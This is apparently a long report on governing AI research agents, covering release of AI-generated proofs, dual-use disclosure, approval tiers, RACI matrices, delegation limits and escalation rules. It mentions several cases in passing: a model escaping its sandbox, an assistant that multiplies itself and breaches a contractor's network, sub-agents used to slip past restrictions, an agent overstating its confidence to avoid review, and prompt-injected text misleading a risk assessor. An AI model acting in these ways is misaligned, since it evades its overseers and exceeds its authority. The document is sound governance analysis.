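Two results in the October release departed from the standard procedure. One was a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. The other was a claim that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. A person edited the write-up of the second result for readability. Both are among the most striking claims in the collection, and an average of three hours does not show how either was produced, so each needs its own account of how the model was prompted, how much computing it used and what people contributed.

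Publishing everything at once also left much of the checking to outsiders. Even at two days each, one specialist would need about six working years to read the 719 remaining manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own area. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Readers could not follow some papers at all. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that a paper on one of his favourite problems would have gone "straight into the bin" at a journal.

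Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That seems right, but waiting also has a drawback. OpenAI had announced in September that its model had solved more than 100 open problems but hadn't named them, so a doctoral student working on an open problem couldn't tell whether to carry on. Once a laboratory has made such an announcement, releasing unfinished proofs, labelled as such, is better than releasing nothing.

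In late October, OpenAI publicly claimed that its model had proved the mathematical soundness of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. OpenAI was sensible to ask outside experts to check the proof first, but it should have waited for them to finish before announcing the claim, because nobody else can test it and OpenAI will have trouble withdrawing it quietly.

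Outside mathematics there is usually no proof checker, so approval has to rely more on a specialist's judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both resulting papers. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may be hard on a rival treatment of their own question, though they also know best which shortcuts would make an answer worthless. A laboratory that took working code and a finished manuscript as signs of readiness could have released both papers.

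### Danger, delay and the H5N1 papers

Correct findings can be the most dangerous to release. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Biosafety rules had governed the experiments, but publication created a separate risk that a reader anywhere might repeat them.

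That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to reproduce the viruses. The board could only advise, but the journals delayed publication. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

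The board had learned more in the meantime. The revised papers made it clearer, for example, that Fouchier's ferrets hadn't died after catching the virus through the air. The board had also heard more about how the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds. And nobody had found a workable way to give the omitted details only to the scientists who needed them, so redaction, which had looked like a compromise, would have withheld the details from those scientists too.

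The six dissenting votes show that qualified people can study the same paper and disagree about its danger. A laboratory should expect such disagreement and decide beforehand who breaks a tie. Fouchier also needed separate permission from the Dutch government, which required him to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad.

Software security has a more routine way to handle dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever maintains the software, allows a fixed time for a repair, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearing house for such reports, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. Under rules it adopted in 2021, Project Zero holds back the details for another 30 days if a fix arrives in time, so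 that users can install it. The same rules cut the deadline to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. In 2025 the team also began announcing that it had reported a flaw within a week of doing so, without saying how the flaw works.

The 90-day deadline stops a maintainer from keeping a flaw secret forever by never fixing it, and it works when someone can fix the flaw before publication. If an agent discovers a prompt that defeats the safety training of a rival company's hosted model, the company can change the model within 90 days, and publication then does little harm. A delay would not make it safe to publish a prompt that defeats a model people have already downloaded, because no one can repair their copies, or to publish a recipe for a pathogen. It would only postpone the damage, so these findings need a decision about whether to publish the details at all.

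### Credit and authorship

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, a thorough search of published papers might not have revealed that the discovery drew on the group's work, because an agent can learn of work from the people doing it long before they publish.

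A similar dispute surrounds OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on related problems, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether researchers can safely bring unpublished work to AI companies' tools. Outsiders can't settle either dispute from the public record. The companies could resolve much of both by examining what their agents and staff had seen, though they would need users' consent to examine private conversations. At the least, a laboratory that knows another group is close to the same result should show that group the draft before the announcement.

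Sometimes credit is missing only because someone missed a reference. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of those problems didn't know about. The mathematics was sound and would have passed a correctness review, so someone also had to check whether it was new.

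Publishers agree that a person must take responsibility for published findings. arXiv, the server where many mathematicians and AI researchers post preprints, announced in January 2023 that authors shouldn't list AI tools as co-authors. Under its policy, each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they were produced, and authors must report significant use of AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted similar rules that year, on the grounds that a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. *Nature* and *Science* also refuse AI authors and ask people to disclose how they used AI. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't already passed peer review, partly because AI had made them so easy to write.

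These rules assume that somebody understands the paper, which may not hold under OpenAI's approach. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier OpenAI release, argued that naming human authors for proofs generated entirely by AI would be dishonest, though the company accepted responsibility for their correctness. A company can promise to fix errors, but answering questions at a seminar takes a person who understands the proofs.

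The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence consists of nine academics who advise AI companies without pay. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) suggests that a paper that a mathematician fully understands should follow the usual path of preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody yet understands the paper, the company should cite the related literature, write the argument up readably, state whether it has a formal proof, and publish the model's name, the prompts and the computing cost. It should also report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and help pay for the work of understanding the result.

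OpenAI followed some of AGMAI's requests in October. It published the number of problems it had attempted and kept a public history of corrections, but it withheld the prompts and the model's name, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It also used its own GitHub repository, although AGMAI had asked for one that no AI company controls.

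### Can review bury bad news?

Any office that can delay dangerous papers can also use that power to hold back embarrassing ones. The risk is greatest for safety findings, because the company that employs the reviewers usually also sells the model. Reviewers can most easily abuse the question "May we disclose it?", since almost any internal result contains something confidential. They can also use danger as an excuse, because a clear description of how a model escaped its sandbox might help someone repeat the escape.

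OpenAI's handling of the GitHub post partly supports the objection. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calculates that the company disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematics. OpenAI may have needed that time to build new safeguards, and it did eventually publish an unflattering account, but it chose the timing itself. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state regular reports on the risks of using their models internally. An earlier draft would have made those reports public, but lawmakers dropped that requirement after companies opposed it.

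Letting agents or individual researchers publish whatever they think important would remove the bottleneck, along with the protection against leaks and dangerous errors. Three narrower rules would make suppression harder:

- **A time limit.** The reviewer has, say, 30 days to decide on a safety finding. If she misses the deadline, the researcher may publish, unless someone has flagged a specific hazard, in which case the decision passes to an independent body.
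- **Written reasons.** A refusal must state which of the four questions the finding fails, which passages cause the problem and when the refusal expires. If a paragraph contains a customer's data, the reviewer can remove the paragraph but not the paper.
- **An outside reader.** Someone who doesn't work for the company sees every refused safety finding in full, along with the reasons.

AGMAI is a useful model for the outside reader. Hairer (2026), a member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members have signed nothing that restricts their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. But AGMAI can't make decisions at a company, and a reader who can't publish or even mention a finding can't do much if the company suppresses it. The company should therefore let the reader publish how many findings it has withheld, for how long and on which grounds.

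Outside readers may also lend a release more authority than they intend. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the October results as confirmed by the advisory group, although the group had advised on their release but hadn't endorsed them. An outside reader should state publicly what she checked.

These rules cannot force an unwilling company to be honest, since it could stop asking awkward research questions, but they do leave evidence. If flattering safety results take a median of five days to clear review and unflattering ones take 60, outside readers can see the gap and the company will have to explain it.

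### Tiers for release

An agent should never publish on its own authority, because an outsider may read the post before anyone can respond to a report. Everything that leaves the organisation therefore belongs to one of the two tiers that require human approval first. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Finding | Approval tier | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Note to the agent's own team | Act alone | A label saying that no person has checked it |
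| Note to the whole organisation | Act and report | A named person reads it within two working days |
| Correction or withdrawal of a published finding | One person approves first | Same-day decision; earlier versions stay public |
| Ordinary preprint or post | One person approves first | The approver understands the work and has answers to all four questions |
| Flaw in someone else's software or model | One person approves first | Private report to the maintainer, then publication after 90 days if a repair is possible |
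| Safety finding about the organisation's own models | One person from outside the product team approves first | Decision within 30 days; an outside reader sees every refusal |
| Large batch, or a result that nobody yet understands | An independent body approves first | Formally checked results go first; the rest carry a clear status label |
| Hazardous result | An independent body approves first | No automatic release; a fresh review every 90 days, and a secure route to people who need the details |

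Suppose the agent that tested the duplicate filter writes up its results. It can send the draft to its own team immediately, but the public version can't be released until a person has rerun the comparison and checked the grader. If the draft also mentions that the filtered model obeys harmful requests more often, that is a safety finding and the 30-day period begins, even if the team leaves it out of the paper.

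## Decision-rights matrices and RACI charts

An approval tier determines when an agent has to wait for approval, but it may not specify who gives it. If a change to a data loader needs one person's approval, three people might each assume that one of the others will give it. Organisations usually prevent this with a table of decisions and roles. Two kinds of table are common, and a laboratory with research agents needs features of both.

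### Delegation-of-authority schedules

A delegation-of-authority schedule has types of decision in its rows, roles in its columns and limits in its cells. This one is illustrative:

| Decision | Team leader | Department head | Chief executive | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy equipment | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | No limit |
| Settle a legal claim | None | $25,000 | $500,000 | No limit |
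| Hire | Temporary staff | Permanent staff | Department heads | Chief executive |

A company's board holds the power to run the company and passes parts of it down. A team leader who wants a $40,000 machine reads along the row in the decision-rights matrix to the first role with a high enough limit, which is the department head. US contracting officers' warrants work in much the same way.

Schedules work well for money because they assign every amount to one role. They don't specify who does the work, whose advice the decider needs, or who should be told the result.

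### RACI charts

A RACI chart covers those roles but usually has no limits. Each cell holds one or more of four letters, which Smith and Erwin, in *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, define as follows:

- Responsible (R): does the work. Several people can share an R.
- Accountable (A): ultimately answers for the activity or decision, with the authority to say yes or no.
- Consulted (C): must give advice before the decision.
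- Informed (I): hears about the decision afterwards.

The RACI chart has no known inventor. Managers have used it since the 1950s, originally as the "linear responsibility chart", according to microTOOL's *What Is RACI?*. King and Cleland (1975), in *The Design of Management Information Systems an Information Analysis Approach*, built on it to design information systems. They modelled how an organisation worked and how it should work, then had managers and analysts negotiate an agreed version. A laboratory could likewise chart who currently approves its agents' work before deciding who should approve it.

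Smith and Erwin's "Rule #1" is that every row must have exactly one A. If a row has none, nobody faces a personal consequence when the work goes wrong. If it has several, each person can leave the decision to the others. They add that authority must accompany accountability, so a person who answers for a decision must be able to refuse it. The University of Washington's *RACI Instructions* (2024) warns of a bottleneck when one person holds every A.

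RACI has two weaknesses when agents do the work. First, one person can be both responsible (R) and accountable (A), as some family members are in Smith and Erwin's example of a household sharing the care of its dog. That is harmless in dog care, but it removes the separation of duties. Second, the A doesn't specify timing. The accountable person might have to approve an action in advance ("one person approves first") or might only answer for it later ("act and report").

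DACI (driver, approver, contributors, informed) is an alternative chart that makes the decider explicit. The driver gathers the evidence and keeps the process moving, and the approver makes the decision. DACI suits decisions such as starting a frontier training run, where an agent could be the driver. It suits routine launches less well because they have no approver. A RACI chart with an added column for the approval tier can cover both.

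### What changes when an agent fills a role

An agent can easily be responsible for work, since laboratories use agents to do work. It can also be consulted, for example when an automated reviewer checks a change before a person decides.

Informing agents is harder than informing people, because a person will probably remember a warning the next day, but an agent that starts that day may never receive it. If a laboratory warns 200 agents about a fault in the shared filter and replaces half of them overnight, the 100 new agents will start work without the warning. Notices for agents therefore belong in a file that every agent loads when it starts.

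Whether an agent can be accountable is more contentious. One argument against the idea is that accountability depends on consequences, and an agent, unlike a biologist, has nothing to lose. On this view, retraining a faulty agent may correct its behaviour, but it no more holds the agent accountable than repairing a faulty machine holds the machine accountable.

It may be impossible to identify which agent made a decision. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that authorised the connection. Punishing another copy wouldn't deter the one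 responsible.

Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty can deter a competent AI agent, conscious or not, by getting in the way of its goals. To give the penalty a stable target, they propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It would hold money and computing power, and could act only with a digital certificate. A fine would take resources that its agents need, so they would have reason to keep out agents with different goals. Badly organised A-corps would eventually run out of money.

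This proposal doesn't transfer well to a laboratory. Research agents own nothing, so cutting an agent's compute budget hurts the research lead whose project runs late, not the agent. The proposal also relies partly on competition to eliminate badly run A-corps. A laboratory can't wait for that when one failure might destroy its only copy of a checkpoint.

### The named owner and the responsibility vacuum

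Organizations usually respond by making a named person accountable for each agent. According to MIT CISR, the telecommunications company One New Zealand had more than fifty AI agents in early 2026 and deploys none without a named business owner. Its chief financial officer was accountable for an agent that reconciled accounts, while a finance leader on the AI team looked after it day to day.

A named owner solves both problems, because the owner can lose a bonus or a job and remains the same person when copies of the agent disappear. This works only if the laboratory's software records the owner and the model version with every action. Arbel and colleagues call such a link to a person "thin" identity and consider it necessary but insufficient, because agents may do harm without telling the people they work for. Inside a laboratory, this risk is a better reason to monitor agents than to make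 them accountable.

An owner could still be accountable in name only. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) uses its title term for a decision that takes effect although nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. The paper compares the rate at which agents produce decisions that need approval (*G*) with the rate at which a person can properly check them (*H*). For example, if a research lead can properly check 12 code changes a day and her agents submit 48, she can approve them all but understand at most 12.

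Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated tests makes this worse, because a row of passed tests is quicker to read than the code and reviewers come to rely on it. They deduce this from stated assumptions and offer no measurements. Two of the assumptions are that the organisation favours speed over careful checking and that every decision needs its own approval, with nobody answering for a batch. A laboratory can change the first by refusing requests after the twelfth, or the second by making the owner answer for the whole batch, including the agents' permissions and the checks on their work. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest batch ownership, which is also how approved experiment budgets work.

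The disagreement is about whether people can fairly be held accountable for actions they had no time to examine. A finance chief is accountable for accounts without reading every entry because she can change the controls, hire more staff or stop the work. An agent's owner should likewise be able to pause the agent, narrow its permissions and refuse more agents than she can supervise, because otherwise she takes the blame without being able to control the work.

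### One matrix for the five decisions

The matrix below combines the tiers from the earlier tables. The research lead owns the agents, and the safety reviewer is a named person outside the team. If a tier requires approval first, whoever is marked A (accountable) gives it. In the other rows, whoever is marked A answers for the action but doesn't have to approve it. Where the automated reviewer is marked C (consulted), it can block an action but not approve one. The dollar amounts are illustrative.

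| Decision | Approval tier | Agent | Automated reviewer | Research lead | Safety reviewer | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiments:** run within an approved plan and budget | Act alone | R, up to $25 a run and $100 a day | C | A | – | – |
| **Experiments:** run with unreleased weights, hazardous data or internet access | One person approves first | R | C | C | A | – |
| **Compute:** exceed a limit once | One person approves first | R | C | A, up to $50,000 | A, above $50,000; otherwise I | – |
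| **Compute:** raise a limit permanently | One person approves first | – | C | R | A | I |
| **Code:** documentation, plotting tools, additional tests | Act and report | R | C | A, I | – | – |
| **Code:** data loaders, filters, training code, existing tests | One person approves first | R | C | A, from the team that owns the file | I | – |
| **Code:** graders, monitoring, permissions | An independent body approves first | R | C | C | C | A |
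| **Training:** continue a frontier model or choose its starting checkpoint | One person approves first | R | C | C | A | I |
| **Training:** employ a new model as a research agent | An independent body approves first | – | – | R | C | A |
| **Release:** note to the whole organisation | Act and report | R | C | A, I | – | – |
| **Release:** ordinary preprint or post | One person approves first | R | C | A, from another team | C | – |
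| **Release:** safety finding about the organisation's models | One person approves first | R | C | C | A | I |
| **Release:** large batch or hazardous result | An independent body approves first | R | C | C | C | A |
| Anything that fits no other row | One person approves first | R | C | C | A | – |
| Changes to this matrix | An independent body approves first | – | – | R | C | A |

Neither AI column contains an A. Each row gives the A to one role, except the row for an agent exceeding a compute limit, where the holder depends on the amount. The safety reviewer holds the A in six rows and must approve the action beforehand in each, so a large laboratory will need several reviewers. When the independent body holds the A, each member could leave the work to the others, so the chair should be accountable for ensuring that the body reaches and records a decision.

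Suppose an agent on the duplicate-filter project wants to repeat its comparison on a larger model for $9,000, but the project has only $4,000 left. The scheduler can compare the price with the balance, so it assigns the request to the row for one-time overruns. The agent doesn't choose the row because it could choose a lenient one. The automated reviewer finds that the estimate omits the cost of testing the trained models and corrects it to $11,000. The research lead sees both figures and the earlier results, and approves this run up to $11,000. The safety reviewer receives a notice.

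Before launch, the agent decides that an unreleased model would give a clearer answer. The lead's approval doesn't cover using that model, so the scheduler holds the job and sends it to the safety reviewer, who approves it on condition that it runs without internet access. The run costs $10,200, and the unused $800 doesn't increase the agent's limit. The record lists the lead as accountable for the money and the safety reviewer as accountable for the use of the model's weights.

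### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, express the same boundary formally. Their "delegation envelope" is the set of actions that an organisation has authorised an agent to take without asking:

*D* = { *a* : *σ*(*a*) and *ε*(*a*) and *π*(*a*) and *ι*(*a*) }

An action *a* belongs to the envelope *D* only if it passes four tests. It must be part of the task the person meant (*σ*), rest on permitted and current information (*ε*), use an allowed method (*π*) and fall within the agent's authority (*ι*). The agent acts when the action is inside the envelope, asks when it is at the boundary, and must escalate or do nothing when it is outside.

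The matrix mostly covers the last test. For instance, an agent may have the authority to merge a plotting tool but still act outside its limits if it relies on test results from last month's version.

Armesto and Kolb illustrate the idea with an agent that rebooks business travel. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must escalate if the trip is international, the fare rises by more than $200 or there is a visa risk. A domestic flight in a different cabin for an extra $150 falls under neither rule. Another line requires approval for a change of cabin but doesn't name an approver. Gaps like this are easy to create even in a short set of rules, so the matrix has a row for cases the other rows don't cover.

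Whether an action passes a test is often uncertain, so Armesto and Kolb also define a version based on probability. The agent may act only if the probability that all four tests hold reaches a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. Suppose each test has a 97% chance of holding and the tests are independent. The chance that all four hold is 0.97⁴, or about 89%, so the action fails a 90% threshold even though each test's probability is above it. Someone other than the agent should check these estimates, since an overconfident agent would otherwise widen the range of actions it may take.

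Limits on authority also cover sequences of actions. An organisation might let an employee both draft and approve payments, but forbid doing both for the same payment. A matrix that lists permissions one action at a time would omit this restriction, so it needs a rule for the combination.

Armesto and Kolb, both executives at a company that develops agent systems, present a framework and propose tests but report no new data. Their definition helps find gaps in a matrix, but it doesn't show that envelopes prevent failures. They acknowledge that an action can be authorised under a harmful policy.

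### Agents that delegate to other agents

When an agent divides its work among sub-agents, authority must not grow as it passes down the chain. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, recommend requiring explicit authorisation for any extra access. Agents' credentials should also expire and be non-transferable.

If each of the four tests in a sub-agent's envelope is at least as strict as its parent's, the sub-agent may take only actions that its parent could have taken. This guarantee fails if the sub-agent has a tool or role that the parent lacks. For example, an agent without internet access could get around that restriction by starting a sub-agent whose default settings include a web browser.

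An agent can also gain authority by asking an existing agent for help. Suppose one agent may use only public models, and another team's agent has access to unreleased weights. The second agent has permission to test those weights, but if it runs a test for the first agent, the first agent's project gains access that nobody approved. The request should therefore include the names of the original agent and its owner, and the software should allow only actions that every agent in the chain is permitted to take. If the second team thinks the test is worthwhile, its research lead can submit it as her own request and take responsibility for it.

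Delegation chains also need a maximum length. If every agent may start five others, two levels of delegation produce 30 sub-agents and three levels produce 155. Bengio and colleagues report that an Anthropic framework limits both the depth of delegation and the number of agents that run at once. They also ask what should happen to an agent's credentials when the agent outlives the session in which a person authorised it. Letting the credentials expire is the safest default because it works even if everyone has forgotten the agent. Until they expire, the owner of the first agent should remain accountable for the whole chain.

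### Overlapping rows, absent approvers and changes to the matrix

The larger comparison fitted two rows because it raised separate questions about money and unreleased weights. Both people must then agree, and each is accountable for one question. Sometimes two rows conflict on the same question. The stricter tier then applies, as with shared code, but that doesn't help when one rule requires what another forbids. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an evidence rule requires a source that a privacy rule bars the agent from opening. The agent should then stop and ask, because following either rule would break the other.

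Smith and Erwin recommend listing roles rather than names in a chart, so that it stays valid when people leave. A laboratory therefore needs a separate roster that names the current holder of each role and at least one deputy. The deputy must meet the same conditions as the holder, so a safety reviewer's deputy can't come from the team that wants the run. If the holder and all deputies are away, the request goes to someone with more authority or waits under the applicable time limit. It never passes to the agent or the automated reviewer. To prevent an agent from asking repeatedly until somebody agrees, a deputy shouldn't reconsider a request that the main approver has refused unless the agent discloses the refusal and has new evidence.

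The independent body has to approve changes to the matrix, as it does for other approval rules. The one exception should be that a safety reviewer can tighten a rule immediately and have the body review the change afterwards. Splitting a row doesn't count as tightening, even if the new rows look more precise. For example, if someone separates "small filter edits" from other data-loader changes and lets agents merge those edits on their own, the agents gain authority.

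The independent body shouldn't choose its own members or remove its own duties from the matrix. Those changes should go to the company's board, which delegated the authority. Requests pending when a rule changes should follow the stricter of the old and new versions, so nobody can submit a request early to avoid a new restriction or hold one back until a rule loosens.

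## When an agent should stop and ask

The decision-rights matrix specifies who answers an agent's requests, but not how often the agent should ask. Asking too rarely lets harmful mistakes through, while asking about everything uses up the time reviewers need for serious cases. A laboratory can set a sensible threshold by comparing the harm from missed mistakes with the time reviewers spend on requests.

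### The ask-or-act inequality

Suppose an action has a chance *p* of being wrong, and a wrong action would cost *L*. If the agent simply acts, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks first, the reviewer catches a share *c* of errors, so the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *c*)*L*. In exchange, the laboratory pays *R* for the reviewer's time and *D* for the delay. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

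*p* × *L* × *c* > *R* + *D*

The numbers in the two requests below are illustrative. The loss for the filter is the earlier estimate for a fault that goes unnoticed for 20 days.

| | Changing the shared data filter | Rerunning a failed batch of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (*p*) | 2% | 10% |
| Loss from an error (*L*) | $200,000 | $500 |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches (*c*) | 60% | 60% |
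| Expected saving from asking | $2,400 | $30 |
| Cost of review (*R*) | $150 for an hour | $25 for ten minutes |
| Cost of delay (*D*) | $400 for four hours | $40 for two hours |
| Should the agent ask? | Yes | No |

The agent is five times as likely to be wrong about the rerun, but reviewing that decision would cost $65, and even a perfect reviewer would save only $50.

Asking about the filter isn't worth the cost if the reviewer is weak. If the only person available doesn't know the code and catches 10% of errors, asking saves $400 and costs $550. The reviewer would need to catch about 14% of errors for asking to break even. Skipping the review doesn't make the change safe, because its expected loss is still $4,000. The laboratory should find a better reviewer, and one who catches 60% of errors would be worth using even if review and delay together cost $2,000.

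The inequality leaves out the chance that a reviewer refuses good work. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good filter changes and each is worth $3,000, this adds about $147 to the cost of asking. The inequality also requires a value for *L*, which nobody can supply for a leaked model or a misaligned successor. Decisions that risk either outcome belong in an approval tier regardless of the result.

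### Fixed thresholds

By the same inequality, the agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 − (*R* + *D*)/(*cL*), which is 99.5% for the filter. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the threshold for a reviewer who is always right. With such a reviewer, if an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) allows for an unreliable recipient, though in that paper the recipient is a stronger AI model that takes over the task. If the recipient succeeds with probability *q* and a handover carries a penalty *γ*, the agent should hand over when its own chance of success is below *q* − *γ*/*L* (ignoring any penalty for finishing the work itself). With *γ* at 5% of *L*, the threshold is 90% for a recipient that succeeds 95% of the time and 65% for one that succeeds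 70% of the time. An agent with an 80% chance of success should therefore hand over to the first recipient but not to the second.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) gives a simpler rule, under which the agent asks if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost is over budget. Because any one of these is enough, a good score on one can't cancel a bad score on another, as it could in GuardedAct's formula. The rule also doesn't require anyone to estimate a loss. But it doesn't account for how good the reviewer is or the harm caused by waiting, and it has no trigger for blast radius. With a confidence threshold of 90%, an agent that is 98% sure of its filter change would go ahead, since the change is cheap and easy to revert. The same agent would stop to ask before deleting the output of a $40 experiment.

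A laboratory can use both the inequality and fixed triggers. The inequality helps the people who draw up the tiers, because they have time to look up past losses. The agent needs fixed triggers that software can check while the agent is working.

### Why stated confidence is an unsafe trigger

Confidence is the weakest of Roitman's three triggers because it relies on the agent's own estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight language models judge when to ask. The models made yes-or-no predictions about records of human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and passing the case to a person. The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by comparing the choices it made with and without information about how accurate the prediction was likely to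 be.

The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Averages could hide errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its overall accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one condition and 27 too high in another.

When GPT-5-mini was told to treat an error as four times as bad as asking, and was given more room to reason, its share of correct choices between asking and acting rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Further training brought another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to almost 100%, but only when the prompt included its likely accuracy. Without that information, it scored about 84% and made up accuracy figures. Models can evidently learn to weigh an error against asking more easily than they can learn how often they are wrong.

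These were mostly small models on short prediction tasks, and newer research agents may judge themselves better. The filter would still be hard for them because its threshold is 99.5%, so an agent would have to tell a 2% chance of error from a 0.5% chance. Checking whether it can would take several hundred recorded changes. A misaligned agent could also claim to be certain to avoid review.

Confidence is more useful where someone has checked it against results. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an automated judge, JEV, whose confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong on most of the workloads in the study. If JEV's confidence is high enough, its verdict stands. Otherwise, a stronger judge decides the case without seeing JEV's answer. The confidence threshold is set using labelled examples and is allowed to lower accuracy by at most two percentage points. With only about 100 labels, the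 stricter version of the test reasonably accepts a threshold only if it loses almost no accuracy.

The safest rule is that an agent can request approval the tier doesn't require when its confidence is low, but can't skip approval the tier does require, however confident it is. An overconfident agent is then no more dangerous than one that follows the tiers without considering its confidence.

Other triggers don't depend on the agent's self-assessment. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, lists an exhausted budget, missing evidence, a failed check, repeated contradictory observations and a request outside the agent's permitted level of autonomy. For a research agent, contradictory observations might be opposite results from two runs of the same test.

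### The parts of an escalation rule

An escalation rule needs six parts. For the shared data filter, they might be:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The edit changes a file that other teams' jobs load |
| Recipient | The filter's owner, then a named deputy |
| Contents of the request | The changed lines, the reason, a sample of documents that the old and new filters treat differently, the jobs affected and the way to revert |
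| Time limit | Four working hours for the owner, then two for the deputy |
| Default if nobody answers | The change doesn't merge |
| What the agent may do meanwhile | Test the change on its own branch, but start no job that depends on it |

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends using fixed rules to decide when an agent must ask for human approval. A language model that reads the same untrusted web page as the agent may be misled by the same planted text and mark a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS would let a model assess the risk, but the fixed rules would then check its assessment.

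Who should receive an agent's question depends on why the agent stopped. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, an agent that can't proceed declares a category such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. A laboratory could send questions about evidence to the research lead and those about policy or authority to the safety reviewer. Counting the stops in each category is also useful. If half of an agent's stops are for missing evidence, it probably needs access to another data set more than it needs another reviewer.

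Requests often contain too little information or too much. AWS warns that a reviewer who sees only the proposed action, without the reasoning, data sources and consequences, can do little more than give a token review. Raw logs contain too much. The request should open with the few facts that could change the answer and link to a full record, which the software saves before it notifies anyone. A script, rather than the agent, should produce the comparison between the old and new filters, so the reviewer has some evidence the agent didn't write.

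### When nobody answers

When a tier requires approval first, the agent should treat silence as a refusal. Otherwise, if reviewers got twice as many requests as they could read, half would take effect unread, and a request sent at three in the morning would nearly always go through. AWS suggests trying a second reviewer or a manager when the time runs out, then falling back on a safe action, typically blocking the operation.

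An agent may treat silence as approval when it could have taken the action under "act and report" anyway. In CHAP's customer support example, an agent notices that a customer with two active orders has mentioned cancelling only one. The agent sends a colleague a short question with fixed options and a default, which applies if the colleague doesn't answer in time. A research agent could do the same when choosing between two ways of splitting a small data set. If the default turns out to be wrong, the agent reruns a $20 test.

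An agent that gets no answer by its deadline can reasonably proceed with a default if the default is easy to undo, the message stated the default and the deadline, and the deadline fell within the recipient's working hours. The log should record "no answer" instead of "approved", or somebody may later count the silence as a sign-off.

If waiting is itself harmful, the default should be a holding action, such as pausing the faulty overnight training run in the earlier example.

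While it waits, the agent can do anything that would still be useful after a refusal, such as writing tests for the new filter or working on another question. It shouldn't spend heavily on the assumption that the answer will be yes, because a reviewer who knows that $5,000 of work depends on her approval will find it harder to refuse. If the request concerns possible misconduct, the work in question should stop first. Pistillo and colleagues recount an OpenAI incident in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

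### What waiting costs

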